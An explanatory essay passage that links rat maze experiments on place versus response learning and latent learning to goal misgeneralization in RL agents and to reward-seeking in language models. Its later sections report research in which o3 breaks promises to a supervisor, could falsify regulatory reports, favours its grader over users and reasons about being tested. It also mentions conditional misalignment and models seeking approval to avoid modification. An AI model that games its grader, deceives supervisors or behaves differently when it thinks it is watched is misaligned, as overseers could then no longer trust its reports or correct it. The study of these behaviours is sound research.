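Experimenters can also shift the balance without surgery, by making rats stressed or anxious. This generally moves them from place strategies towards response strategies, consistent with Tolman's list of causes of narrow maps. In experiments that Goodman reviews, Kim and colleagues (2001) and Schwabe and colleagues (2008) found more response learning in other kinds of maze after chronic restraint or unpredictable shocks. Packard and Wingard (2004) found that drugs that cause anxiety had a similar effect in the plus-maze. Even a tone that had earlier accompanied a shock could make rats rely more on the turn. Schwabe and colleagues (2007) found a comparable effect of stress in people.

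Stress probably does more than strengthen the habit of turning. Doses of anxiety-producing drugs that help rats learn the response task also make them slower to learn the place task. Goodman suggests that stress may favour the turn indirectly, by weakening the system that competes with it. Stress would then act like silencing the hippocampus late in training, when the rat has learned the turn well enough to fall back on it. If so, stress should do less to produce a consistent turn in a rat that has barely learned one. An experimenter could test this by stressing rats just before an early probe and just before a late one.

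If a rat is stressed throughout training and then makes the old turn, it may have learned the turn better than other rats did, or it may have learned both solutions as usual and used the turn because of the stress. Starting the stress only after training avoids this ambiguity, for the same reason that giving lidocaine just before the probe does.

The studies of overtraining showed that the findings on sex and oestrogen in rats are mixed. Men and women do not differ significantly in the strategies they choose across various dual-solution tasks.

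All these effects depend on brain systems and hormones that have no established counterpart in RL agents. A designer can increase the penalty for failure in training, but this changes what the agent learns. It doesn't put a trained agent into a different state, as restraint does with a trained rat. Once a simple network's weights are fixed, only its input can determine which of two solutions it uses, apart from any randomness in how it picks its actions.

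### An actor and a critic with different proxies

Artificial networks can also contain more than one solution. In the CoinRun agent, the actor, which chose the moves, learned to go right, while the critic, which estimated future reward, learned to assign high value to the wall.

This resembles the overtrained rat in that the agent's behaviour showed only one of the two solutions. But the actor and critic did not compete for control, because the critic never chooses a move. Switching off the critic in the finished agent would not change what the actor does, whereas a rat with a silenced caudate nucleus goes to a different arm.

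The critic's proxy could still affect behaviour later. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's moves to reinforce. If designers resumed training on new levels, an actor that moved right would be corrected partly using estimates from a critic that assigned high value to walls, at least until the new rewards had corrected the critic too. The proxy could also affect behaviour if designers built a planner that searched for positions the critic rated highly. Such a planner might stop at the wall, even though the original agent had always run through it. Langosco and colleagues tried neither, so how much the mismatch would matter is unknown.

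### Cheese and corner in one network

The network that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese is more like a rat with two solutions. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Turner and colleagues, analyzed the network and concluded that it pursued several goals, depending on the context. Whether the network moved the mouse to the cheese or to the corner depended partly on how close the cheese was to the point where the two routes split.

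A single policy can therefore seem to have learned the intended goal in one maze and the proxy in the next. Asking which goal it "really" has assumes it has only one. The same problem arises in interpreting the behavior of the rats that faced a moved platform.

Turner and colleagues also intervened inside the network. When the network processes an image of the maze, each unit produces a number called an activation. The units are grouped into *channels*, and the units in a channel respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image. The researchers found 11 channels that tracked where the cheese was.

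One of their methods works much like an injection of lidocaine. They ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted one layer's activations without the cheese from its activations with it. The difference was roughly the effect of the cheese on that layer. When they subtracted this difference from the layer's activations while the mouse was moving, the mouse tended to ignore the cheese and go towards the corner. The cheese was still visible in the image, and the network's weights were unchanged.

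Raising activations in the cheese-tracking channels at a chosen position often drew the mouse to a part of the maze that contained no cheese. This control was only partial, and some positions worked better than others. Later work also localised corner-seeking to particular channels.

The two kinds of intervention support different conclusions. When researchers remove the effect of the cheese and the mouse goes to the corner, the attraction to the corner must already have been in the network, just as the rats' knowledge of the old place must have been there before the lidocaine. When they add activations and the mouse runs to an arbitrary square, this shows that the network can steer to a location marked in that channel, but not that it had a goal of reaching that square.

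A negative result from editing is also hard to interpret. Several channels carry information about the cheese, so switching off one may change little. Shepard and Curtis had the same problem with the floor of their maze, because rats that lost one cue could use another. Showing that a network no longer contains a solution would require ruling out every channel, and every combination of channels, that might support it.

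The rat and the network may also differ in how their two solutions arose. In the rat, the evidence points to partly separate brain systems that learn at different rates. The cheese network is one policy trained by one algorithm, and two systems aren't needed to explain why it is drawn to both the cheese and the corner. Both predicted reward, and nothing in training favored relying on just one.

### Behaviour that returns with its trigger

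The solutions described so far survived without ever losing reward. More often, an agent does something its designers don't want, and they train it until it stops. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied what may remain after such training. The behaviour can be absent from ordinary tests but return when the input resembles a context that triggers it. This is called *conditional misalignment*.

Suppose an agent pursues a proxy everywhere, and its designers correct it by training it on levels where pursuing the proxy lowers its reward. None of these levels contains a red floor. At least two policies would now earn the highest possible reward. One pursues the intended goal everywhere, and the other pursues it everywhere except on red floors. Further training on the same levels, however long, gives the agent no extra reward for choosing the first.

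The resulting policy then depends on how the network generalizes. The agent may well drop the old behaviour on red floors too, as designers hope, but they cannot infer this from its success on the corrective levels or on a test set drawn from those levels.

Animals show such conditional behaviour even when no one has tried to correct them. When Kosaki and colleagues fed rats their fill of the training pellets, the group's preference shifted from going to the old place to making the old turn. The change in the rats' state triggered this shift, while the maze stayed the same. Someone who tested only rats that wanted the pellets could easily have overlooked how many had also learned the turn.

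A probe trial therefore shows which solution acted under the test conditions, but it is poor evidence that no other solution exists. An agent that goes to the cheese in every test maze can pursue the intended goal in mazes like those. It may also have a tendency to go to the corner, which matters if anything in its later surroundings could trigger it.

More tests help only if the trigger can occur in the situations they are drawn from. If it occurs in one situation out of 1,000, then 1,000 independent tests will miss it about 37% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. It is more efficient to vary the conditions that might decide between solutions, as experimenters did when they fed a rat before the probe or moved the platform.

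The most direct way to reveal a second solution is to switch off the one that normally acts, because the experimenter doesn't need to know what triggers the other. In the plus-maze, lidocaine brought out the place strategy, which nothing in the rats' second week of training would have done. But Packard and McGaugh knew which region to inject, and Turner and colleagues knew they were looking for cheese. If nobody has yet identified a network's solutions, researchers would first have to find out which activations to remove.

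## What animals learn without reward

The place strategy that Packard and McGaugh uncovered had led their rats to food throughout training. But rats also learn things about a maze that have never brought them food, and use that knowledge later if they need something there. Psychologists call this *latent learning*. It matters for the study of goals because the rats gain the knowledge before they have a goal that uses it.

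### Food on the eleventh day

Blodgett introduced the term "latent learning" in 1929. He ran three groups of rats through a six-unit maze once a day and counted an error whenever a rat entered a blind alley. One group found food at the end from the first day, one from the third and one from the seventh. Until then, the rats in the two later groups ate in their home cages after the run. Their errors hardly fell during this time but dropped steeply once they had found food in the maze.

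Tolman and Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups and a maze of 14 T-shaped units. A rat that guessed at every junction would enter seven blind alleys per run on average, not counting repeat visits.

| Food in the maze | Errors |
|---|---|
| Every day | Fell steadily |
| Never | Fell somewhat, then stayed high |
| From day 11 | Like the never-fed rats until day 11, like the always-fed rats from day 12 |

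The late-fed rats first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so it could not affect their choices until day 12. By then they had eaten in the maze once, and the always-fed rats had eaten there 11 times. Yet the two groups did equally well on day 12, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure of the data.

If each meal strengthened the correct turns only a little, one meal could not reduce errors as much as 11 meals. The late-fed rats must have learned much of the layout during the runs without food, although their error counts then showed little of this learning. An error count therefore measures performance, which depends on both what the rat knows and whether it has a reason to use that knowledge. Excitement about the food is not enough to explain the improvement, because it might make a rat run faster but would not help it choose the correct turns.

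These rats might still have learned something simpler than the maze's layout. A blind alley forces a rat to stop and turn round, so a rat could come to dislike blind alleys without knowing where anything is. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt, at the University of Iowa, avoided this problem by using a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. Their rats had eaten and drunk their fill before each session, but ran anyway because after each run the experimenters moved them from the end of the arm to a cage with other rats. Each rat made four runs a day for seven days, two to each side.

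Spence and Lippitt then made half of the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats went right more often than left. Each rat had made 14 runs to each side with the same mild reward, so it had no reason to form a stronger habit of turning one way.

During this training, the rats had learned where both food and water were, and their need on the test day determined which they sought. It would therefore make little sense to ask which of the two they had learned to pursue. The experimenters added a need that had played no part in training, whereas outcome devaluation spoils a reward the animal worked for in training.

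### The stimulus-response replies

Both sides agreed that rats make fewer errors with experience, as Dolan and Dayan note, but they disagreed about why. Tolman thought latent learning counted against every theory of learned responses, including those that did not rely on reward. Edwin Guthrie, for example, held that an animal tends to repeat whatever it last did in a situation, rewarded or not. Tolman objected in *A Reply to Professor Guthrie* (1938) that latent learning takes place even though the rats do not make the correct responses appreciably more often.

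Psychologists who thought reward was necessary for learning replied that Blodgett's rats did get a reward, because the experimenter took them out of the maze at the end of each run and they ate later. In Spence and Lippitt's experiment, being returned to other rats was rewarding enough to keep the rats running. A mild reward might build habits that have little effect on behavior until a better reward is available.

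Hull's later theory, from 1952, allowed for this. In his 1943 theory, a larger reward made for a stronger habit. In the revised version, habit strength depends on the number of rewarded trials, and the size of the reward enters separately as *incentive*. If hunger stays the same, the tendency to make a response is roughly

tendency = incentive × habit strength.

Suppose habit strength after n trials is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and the incentive is 0.1 for leaving the maze and 1 for food. After 11 trials without food, habit strength is 0.91, but the tendency to act on the habit, which is habit strength times incentive, is only 0.09. One meal raises the incentive to 1 and the tendency to 0.91, the same as in a rat that has eaten there every day. The theory thus reproduces the sudden improvement without assuming that the rat has a map, but it now separates what the rat has learned from how far it acts on it,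 as Blodgett's experiment had suggested.

Spence and Lippitt's result is harder to explain this way, because a single incentive value would favour both arms equally. Stimulus-response theorists explained it with the *anticipatory goal response*. A rat that sees food may make slight chewing movements even when it is full. After several runs, the sight of the left arm may set off these movements, and the feeling of making them becomes linked to turning left. Later, hunger makes the chewing movements stronger at the junction, and the feeling of chewing triggers the left turn. Thirst does the same for licking movements and the right turn.

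This explanation uses only stimuli and responses, but the chewing now serves the same function as an expectation of food. The two theories were also similar in form. When Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl formalized Tolman's theory in the early 1950s, they too multiplied a learned term by a motivational one. In their version, the animal learned that an action in a certain situation leads to a certain outcome, and the motivational term was the value of that outcome. The remaining disagreement was largely about whether the learned term includes the outcome.

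*Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed how 48 introductory psychology textbooks present these experiments. Jensen considers it an error to write that the experiments prove reward is unnecessary for learning, or that behavioural theories could not explain them. *Edward Chace Tolman* (Ritchie, 1964), a memoir by one of Tolman's collaborators, credits him with exposing ambiguities in the belief that learning requires reward, but not with refuting it.

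### A mixed record

Latent learning also proved less dependable than the textbooks suggest. Donald Thistlethwaite reviewed the research in 1951, covering 76 references, and concluded that the effect was real. But the results varied with the design of the experiment, and supporters of Hull's theory disputed his interpretation.

In the same year, Meehl and MacCorquodale reported that they had failed to find Blodgett's effect. They also published an experiment in which rats entered fewer blind alleys over time without any obvious reward. If unrewarded rats already avoid blind alleys, they have less room to improve suddenly when food arrives, so the lack of a sudden improvement does not show that they have learned nothing.

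Spence and Lippitt got a negative result in 1946 with rats that were thirsty during training. The rats found water on one side of a Y-maze and food on the other. When the experimenters later made them hungry, the rats kept going to the water side. Tolman could attribute this to strong motivation, one of his four causes of narrow maps, while Hull's supporters could attribute it to a habit that water had rewarded. Either way, a strong goal during training can stop an animal from using, or perhaps from acquiring, knowledge that would serve a different goal. RL agents usually have such a goal throughout training.

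Rosenberg and colleagues studied unrewarded exploration again, with modern tracking, in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021). Their maze was a corridor that forked repeatedly into 64 dead ends, one of which supplied water to thirsty mice. Mice that were not thirsty and got no water there also explored the maze. The thirsty mice could make long direct runs to the water after only about ten drinks. Such a run required about ten correct two-way choices in a row, which a mouse choosing at random would make once in 1,024 attempts. Many of the mice improved abruptly, from one minute to the next.

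The mice also ran straight home from deep inside the maze on their first attempt, so they had learned the way out while wandering in. Even if home is itself rewarding, as Hull's supporters would have pointed out, it could not have strengthened a route that the mouse had not yet run. Rosenberg and colleagues found, however, that most of the search for water can be explained by simple rules about which way to turn next, which require no memory of the places a mouse has visited.

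### The limits of the map

Tolman took latent learning as evidence of a map, but a rat could pass all these tests by remembering which turn leads to which corridor. A map should also let it work out a route it has never run. In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish set out to test a more precise version of Tolman's theory of expectancies in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*. In their experiment, 36% of the rats took the most direct path to the food, but critics suspected that they were running towards a lamp.

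The rats had made only 12 training runs along the original, roundabout route before they faced the fan of new paths, 12 of them long. If they had picked among the long paths at random, they would have chosen each one about 8% of the time. The path they chose most often ended about four inches in front of the old entrance to the food box. The only other path that many rats chose led straight towards the side of the room where the food had been.

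Ritchie's follow-up suggests that the rats may have known only which side of the room the food was on. He trained 50 rats in a T-maze, half with food at the end of one arm and half at the end of the other. He then rotated the starting path and table 180 degrees and again offered a fan of paths. The 42 rats that chose a path within seven minutes tended to take ones that ran straight towards the correct side of the room, and most did not head for the spot where the food had been. Tolman concluded that their maps were not altogether narrow, but not accurate either.

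Later tests have given less support to the idea that animals form cognitive maps. In a 2013 paper, *Cognitive maps and spatial inference in animals*, Grieves and Dudchenko reported that rats failed to take a novel shortcut but could take one they had experienced before. Andrew Bennett had argued in 1996 that no experiment had conclusively shown a cognitive map in any animal, because none had ruled out simpler explanations for apparent shortcuts. An animal may recognise a familiar landmark from a new angle, or keep track of its direction and distance from home as it moves. Bennett wanted researchers to stop using the term "cognitive map".

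The evidence for latent learning does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. A rat that knows only the corridors it has run can still use them for a new purpose, but it can't be relied on to find unfamiliar connections between places.

### Salt-starved rats

Spence and Lippitt's rats knew from ordinary life that food is good when they are hungry. In an experiment published in 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested rats with a need the rats had never had. A metal lever came out of the cage wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device squirted extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats found this repulsive and soon kept away from the lever, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall.

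The experimenters then injected the rats with two chemicals that produce severe salt deprivation. When the lever next appeared, without any salt water, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it. They had never tasted the salt water while they needed salt, so no past reward could have made the lever attractive.

Byrnes (2020), in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, used the experiment to think about inner alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goal its designers tried to give it. In Byrnes's account, one part of the brain learns a predictive model of the world from scratch, and another part is innate. The innate part cannot read the learned model, because evolution does not fix how a rat will represent a lever. But it can learn to recognise the activity that usually comes just before the taste of salt, using signals from the taste buds as the correct answer. An inborn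 rule can then reward that activity whenever the body lacks salt.

Byrnes suggested that AI designers might do something similar. They could train a separate module to detect when a system expects a certain kind of outcome, and reward or penalise the system for the expectation. Designers could then influence how the system values situations it has not yet encountered. Byrnes offered this as an idea worth exploring and did not claim it would be safe.

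One of several objections in the replies came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who rejected the claim that evolution had successfully installed a goal. He argued that evolution selected for the number of surviving descendants, a concept rats don't have. They ended up with complicated machinery for salt and much else, which looks like a simple goal to people only because people have similar machinery. Byrnes answered that his comparison was with a different stage. He pictured AI developers writing the innate part directly, as the genome specifies it in each rat, instead of searching for it blindly as evolution did.

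Adam Gleave, an AI researcher, questioned whether the rats had done anything that RL could not. An agent with a model of its environment could predict that the lever leads to salt water, look up how much reward salt water would now bring, and act accordingly. Byrnes replied that this works only if the agent can query the true reward function about a situation it has never encountered. DeepMind's AlphaZero can do this because it has access to the rules of the game, which determine who has won. Its successor MuZero has to learn to predict reward from rewards it has received, and a rat that worked like MuZero would have no data on salt deprivation. Gleave agreed that a planner without access to the reward function could not solve the problem.

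Adam Shimi pointed out that if the brain rewards the thought of salt, a rat could sit and think about salt instead of seeking it. Byrnes revised the proposal so that the brain rewards a rise in the expectation of salt and penalizes a fall. A rat that stops expecting salt without having tasted any then loses what it gained. Another reader, Kevin Lacker, found the result unremarkable, since babies seek the nipple without having practised. Unlike nipples for babies, though, levers that signal salt water were not part of the environment in which rats evolved.

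Byrnes later withdrew parts of the argument. The lever had never delivered anything, so a rat that gnawed it was reacting differently to a signal, not carrying out a plan to get salt. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about goal-directed action than Spence and Lippitt's, in which the rats went to where the food or water was.

### When a new need is not enough

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) compares the salt result with other experiments that seem to contradict it. In work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, but other rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training clearly preferred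 the lever. The rats had to learn from experience that sugar water is good for thirst before they could use that knowledge to choose.

The delay between action and outcome may explain the difference. The salt water arrived as the lever withdrew, while a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to a tray and open its flap. Balleine's 1992 experiment supports this. Rats that had learned to press for food while hungry kept pressing when full, but seldom opened the flap. Being full immediately affected the action closest to the food, but not the earlier one. Byrnes proposes in a 2024 essay that innate reactions respond mainly to what is about to happen, while a learned sense of value extends to later outcomes but depends on experience.

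A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas shows how easy it is to overestimate what rats know. One door led to salt water and another to plain water. Pressing a lever opened the salt-water door for some rats and the plain-water door for others, while the other door opened by itself from time to time. When the experimenters induced a need for salt, the rats pressed more, but those whose lever had only ever given them plain water pressed as often as the rest. Apparently the cage as a whole had come to signal salt, and pressing the lever was the most obvious thing to do there. If the experiment had included only rats whose lever gave salt water, the extra pressing would have looked like a plan to get salt.

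An animal can therefore know where to find something it needs and still not seek it, if it hasn't connected the thing with the need. Spence and Lippitt's rats had already connected food with hunger, which may be why the test worked on the first run.

### Three ways to store a maze

RL researchers can choose what an agent stores about its environment, and this determines what it has to relearn when its reward moves. Consider a maze in which a corridor leads from the start to a junction, with one arm on the left and one on the right. Food worth 1 point lies in the left arm. Beside the start there is also a crumb worth 0.2, which the agent can take instead of entering. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Three agents have explored both arms and then learned to go left for the food:

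- An agent with a *plain policy* stores only which action to take at the start and at the junction.
- An agent with a *world model* stores where each action leads and where the food is, and works out what to do when it has to choose.
- An agent with a *successor representation*, an idea that Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores how often it expects to visit each place after each action, with later visits counting for less. It stores the reward at each place separately.

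The last agent calculates the value of an action a by adding up the rewards r(s) at all places s, each weighted by the stored prediction M(a, s):

Q(a) = Σ M(a, s) × r(s)

Entering the corridor leads to the junction with a weight of 1 and then to the left arm with a weight of 0.9. The value of entering is 0.9 × 1, or 0.9, which is higher than the value of the crumb.

The experimenter then moves the food to the right arm and shows each agent the change by placing it first in the empty left arm and then in the right arm. The plain policy stays the same, because the agent has made no turn that the food could reward. That agent will keep entering and going left until unrewarded runs change its habits. The world-model agent calculates that entering and turning right is worth 0.9, and goes to the food on its first run.

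The agent with the successor representation goes right if it starts at the junction, because its prediction for a right turn includes the right arm. If it starts at the beginning, it takes the crumb, because its stored prediction for entering still assumes that it will turn left afterwards. That prediction gives the right arm zero weight, so entering seems worthless.

| What changes | Plain policy must relearn | Successor representation must relearn | World model must relearn |
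|---|---|---|---|
| The food moves to the right arm | Which way to turn | Where the food is, and earlier predictions that assumed a left turn | Where the food is |
| A wall closes off the left arm while the food stays there | That entering no longer pays | That the turn is blocked, and earlier predictions that counted on it | That the turn is blocked |

The agent with the successor representation would have done better if it had trained without reward. If it had only wandered, turning left half the time, its prediction for entering would give each arm a weight of 0.45. Food in either arm would then make entering worth 0.45, more than the crumb. Running repeatedly to one reward limits what this agent can do later, much as Tolman believed that repetition narrows a rat's map.

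Rats behave in some ways like the agents that store more than a policy. Byrnes's 2024 essay mentions experiments, including one by Gonzalez and Diamond from 1960, in which rats walked down an alley to an empty box. The experimenters later put the rats directly into the same box when it was full of food, and the next time the rats were in the alley, they ran. A plain policy could not have changed, because the rats had not reached the food by running. The result does not show whether they used a world model or a successor representation, because either would produce it. People seem to use a mix of both. Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, found that people adapted better when rewards changed than when the connections between places did.

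The late-fed rats of 1930 are hard to explain with a plain policy for a similar reason. If value spreads back from the food one junction at a time, a single meal should improve only the last of the 14 choices. An algorithm that credits every step of the rewarded run could learn faster, but it would also reinforce the blind alleys the rat entered on that run.

### Latent learning in artificial agents

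Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, tested whether artificial networks show anything like the rats' ability. They modelled one of their tasks on Tolman's mazes. An agent moved through a set of fixed mazes made of small rooms, seeing only the five-by-five squares around it, and received a cue indicating which of 20 objects to find. In each maze, 15 of the objects were targets during training. The agent passed the other five many times but never had to go to them. These five differed from maze to maze, so the agent learned how to look for every object, but not in every maze.

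Some agents learned by RL from images of the maze. Others learned to imitate the best routes from a version of the maze made of text characters. Both kinds found the trained objects from new starting points but did much worse with the five latent objects. They still reached the latent objects some of the time, but an agent can also do that by exploring until it comes across the object. The RL agents could not simply have ignored the latent objects, because part of their training required them to reconstruct what they saw.

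Simpler tasks with text show the problem more clearly. A network that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Whom did Plato teach?" It can also answer "Who taught Aristotle?" if the original sentence is in its input, but usually fails otherwise. One test used 1,000 invented entities and trained the network on nearly all relations in both directions, but held out 200 reversals. The network scored close to zero on those 200, although it had learned the facts and how to reverse a relation.

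Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to how the network is trained. Each update changes the weights to improve the network's performance on the task it was just given, and nothing in training encourages it to store the same experience in a form that would help with a different task later. The rat may have an advantage because its hippocampus records particular episodes, which the rat can use later for a new purpose. Damage to the hippocampus impairs latent learning in some experiments, though not in all.

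To test the idea, the researchers gave the networks a substitute for such a memory. Before each task, they placed records of relevant past episodes in the network's input, mixed with irrelevant ones in most tasks. This nearly solved the held-out reversals. It also helped significantly in the mazes, but the agents remained far worse at finding latent objects than at finding trained ones, since reaching an object takes a long series of correct moves and a reversal takes only one fact. Irrelevant records alone gave little benefit, and neither did larger batches of training data, so the improvement came from what the relevant records contained.

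The networks also had to learn to use a record. When trained without examples in which a fact and its reversal appeared together, a network with retrieval got only about 12% of the held-out reversals right. RL agents trained on one target per episode, which had therefore never needed to reuse what they had just seen, failed to find the latent objects even with retrieval.

The experimenters chose the relevant records themselves. An agent acting alone would have to recognise which past episode matters for a goal it has just received, and that may be the harder part. Memory retrieval may also not always be necessary, since networks without it generalised fairly well when related facts gave strong hints about the answer.

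### Redirecting an agent or giving it a goal

Spence and Lippitt's rats show most directly that learning without reward can serve different goals. The same 28 runs prepared some rats to go left and others to go right, making both goals easy to pursue as soon as the rat had a need, without favouring either. Designers who give an agent wide knowledge of its environment can expect something similar if they can change what it seeks. In the mazes of Lampinen and colleagues, the cue lets them do this. The CoinRun agent has no such input, so redirecting it would take further training or a direct change to its network.

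A world model alone would not have prevented that agent from going the wrong way. Even with an exact model of where the coin, the wall and every obstacle were, the agent would have needed a learned prediction of reward to plan its route, and that prediction could have favoured the wall, as the real agent's critic did. The same ambiguity would remain in the reward prediction.

That is still useful, because designers who discover the mistake can correct the prediction without changing the rest of the agent. They can do better if the agent can check the true reward function for situations it has not met, as in Gleave's example. It would then learn that the wall is worth nothing before going there. But this requires a reward function that is correct in those situations, and the agent's knowledge makes it more effective at pursuing whatever the function rewards.

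Reward-free learning may affect goals indirectly, by changing which cues the learner notices later. Earlier training had this effect on the rats that learned to use stable landmarks or to ignore uninformative surroundings, but that training used rewards, so those experiments only suggest what exposure alone might do. An experiment in CoinRun could test this by first letting two groups of agents explore levels without reward. Coins and walls would appear separately for one group and always together for the other. Both groups would then train on the usual levels, with the coin at the end. If one group later ran past a displaced coin more often than the other, that would show that exposure had influenced the goal. If the groups differed only in how quickly further training corrected them, exposure would have affected only how easily designers could redirect them.

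## Varied training and reward-seeking in language models

The CoinRun agent learned from reward, but nothing suggests that it represented reward. A large language model may well do so. Developers first train this kind of network to continue text, a stage called *pretraining*, and the text includes descriptions of how developers train such networks. Many developers then use RL, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and a *grader*, usually an automatic program, scores each attempt. Such a model could learn the goal of doing whatever the grader rewards, which no rat or maze agent is likely to have.

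*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it for some further purpose, such as keeping their developers from modifying them, because the two look the same as long as a grader is present.

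### A proxy that loses no reward

Varied training removes a proxy only if pursuing the proxy reduces reward in some training situation. Suppose the reward is correct in every training situation. A reward-seeker that can accurately predict what the grader rewards will then do what the designers intended in all of them, because doing so maximizes reward. It will behave like an agent with the intended goal on every level. Its regret will be zero on all of them, so an adversary that selects levels by regret will have no basis for choosing one over another.

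A reward-seeker and an agent with the intended goal behave differently when there is no grader, when the grader can no longer affect any outcome the model pursues, or when the grader makes mistakes. In the last case, the reward-seeker gets more reward, so further training favours it.

Designers could try to create a distinguishing level by secretly grading a task that appears to be ungraded. A reward-seeker that did the task carelessly would lose reward. But this correction would be equally consistent with two lessons, "always do the task properly" and "expect hidden graders". Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that a model may find it easier to adjust its expectations about what is rewarded than to start reasoning from the intended motives.

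Researchers disagree about whether to expect RL to produce reward-seekers. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for picking up litter gets better at recognising and seeking litter, but doesn't necessarily come to value the reward. The CoinRun agent fits this description. By contrast, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. Højmark's group adds that tracking the grader works under almost any reward function. Neither argument shows what a particular training run will produce.

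### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A test for reward-seeking has to put the grader's wishes in conflict with someone else's. Researchers can state the conflict in the model's instructions, but a capable model may then recognise that it is being tested. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

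They therefore changed the model's beliefs by *fine-tuning*, a short round of further training. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. The documents described only what each authority preferred and never how an AI model behaved, so the model had no examples of behavior to imitate. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy trained on about 20 million *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process.

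The preferences mostly concerned trivial points of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure of reward-seeking is

gap = logit R(grader wants double, users want single) − logit R(grader wants single, users want double),

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). If both copies write double quotation marks equally often, the gap is zero. If each copy follows its grader, the gap is positive. Using the logit keeps the measure sensitive when a style is already very common or very rare.

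An earlier version of the test failed because it gave the model only one authority's preference. Højmark and colleagues had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with EU law and adopted the style, so it seemed that any authority could sway it. Giving the model conflicting preferences from two authorities removes this ambiguity, much as moving Curtis's rubber sheet gave a clearer result than removing it would have.

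To check the improved test, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The unmodified model had already favoured the grader, and the training had shifted this preference towards the users without fully reversing it.

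### Four stages of one training run

The researchers then applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one RL run, before any safety training. They compared every pair of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. The six pairs, three points of style and two directions for each preference required 36 fine-tuned models per stage.

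The tendency to side with the grader over each of the three other authorities rose from the early to the late stages, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks. The gaps between those three authorities changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

A higher-stakes test used documents about honesty. In one condition, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other condition swapped their preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

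| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents made the late version honest when the grader seemed to favor honesty. They did not cause its dishonesty, since it had broken the promise about as often before receiving them. Results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

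Like outcome devaluation, this test changes what the learner knows about the results of an action and then measures whether its behaviour changes. But more training had the opposite effect. Overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted, while the late version of o3 was much more sensitive than the early one to what its actions would earn. Varied training may partly explain the difference. A rat with one lever repeats one action for one outcome, whereas rats that worked two levers for different foods often stayed sensitive to devaluation. The comparison is only an analogy, because o3 learned about its grader from documents, while a sated rat learns about its food by eating it.

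The rise might also have occurred because later versions absorbed the documents better. The small gaps between users and leadership do not rule this out, because a model with no preference between them would show no gap however well it had learned the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none accounted for the rise. They also acknowledge that the evidence comes from a single run, that most of the tasks were short, and that they had to revise the documents and fine-tuning method extensively before the test worked reliably.

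*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the new documents may not have worked well enough to reveal it. Either way, the o3 result has not yet been shown to hold for RL on language models in general.

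### Reasoning about graders

Models such as o3 write out a *chain of thought* before answering, which gives researchers a second kind of evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya searched these texts for *metagaming*, or reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. It became more common over the same RL run in tests of both alignment and engineering skill. In the alignment tests, the share of cases in which o3 remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment tasks. In one of these tests, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

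The researchers saw very little successful cheating in the training tasks over this period. A model that earns points by cheating has a reason to study its grader, so the rarity of cheating is evidence against faulty rewards as the cause of the increased talk about graders. This fits the argument that a correct reward does not discourage reward-seeking. It does not show that each increase in such talk reflects an increase in reward-seeking, because a model can discuss its grader and still ignore it.

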